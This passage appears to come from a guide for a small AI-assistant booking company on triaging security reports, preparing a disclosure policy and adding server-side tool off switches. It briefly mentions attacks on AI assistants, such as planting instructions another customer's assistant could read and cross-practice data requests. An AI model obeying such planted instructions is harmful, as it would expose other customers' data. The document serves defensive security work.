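| A long general warning or raw output from a scanner | Ask what harm an attacker could do to a customer, and close the report if no specific answer comes |
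| A request for payment before any details | Ask once for the details, and don't pay to find out |
| Real customers' data and a demand for money | Save everything, switch off the likely tool, and call a lawyer and the police |

If the first check takes ten minutes, twenty reports a month will take a little over three hours. Sam should also check whether any "leaked" client exists, in case an honest tester has mistaken something the model made up for a leak, as requilence did with ChatGPT. Sam can check the logs to see whether the calendar tool returned anything.

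A criminal may have found a real flaw, so Sam has to investigate the claim even while refusing the demand. Paying doesn't prove that the sender has deleted the data, and it doesn't remove any duty to notify others.

### What to prepare beforehand

A company with five employees can prepare for all this in about two working days. The costs in this table are rough estimates.

| What the company needs | What it involves | Cost |
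|---|---|---|
| A security.txt file | A contact address, an expiry date and a link to the policy | Ten minutes, and a few more each year to renew it |
| A half-page policy | What people may test, how to report it and what the company promises | Two hours with a template, and perhaps a few hundred dollars for a lawyer to check it |
| One responsible person and a deputy | An inbox that both of them read and no AI agent answers | About half an hour a week when things are quiet |
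| An off switch for each tool | A setting that the server checks before every call | A day of programming, and a short test every few months |

The switch has to be in the server's code, not the system prompt. While adding it, Sam should make the server log the ID of the practice whose page each request came from and the ID of the practice the request specified. Storing only those IDs takes very little space and keeps clients' names out of the logs.

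Ready-made wording saves most of the drafting. For the booking company, the whole policy could read:

> You may test our chat page, our server and our calendar and email tools. Please use your own trial practices with "Redtest" in the name, invented appointments and email addresses you own. Send no more than 200 messages a day. Don't test our model provider, our cloud host, or the outside calendar and email services, and don't leave instructions where another customer's assistant could read them. If you see a real person's data, stop, don't copy it, and tell us the record's ID. Send reports to our security address, and a person will answer within two working days. We don't pay for reports, but we'll credit you if you like. Please give us time to fix the flaw before you publish it. If you act in good faith and follow these rules, we consider your research authorized and won't take legal action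 over it.

Before publishing this, Sam should check that the model provider's terms allow this kind of testing. Companies whose products fall under the Cyber Resilience Act will need a disclosure policy and a contact address from December 2027 anyway.

Founders may worry that publishing a policy like this invites attacks. No study seems to have compared attacks on similar companies with and without a policy, and the indirect evidence is mixed. CodeWall found McKinsey by looking for organisations with public disclosure guidelines, so a policy can attract a tester. But nothing suggests that Casco chose its sixteen start-ups for their policies, and thieves can attack a company whether or not it has one. The more likely problem is an increase in bad reports, which offering no money should limit. If there are still too many reports, Sam can narrow the policy for future tests and keep the contact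 address open.
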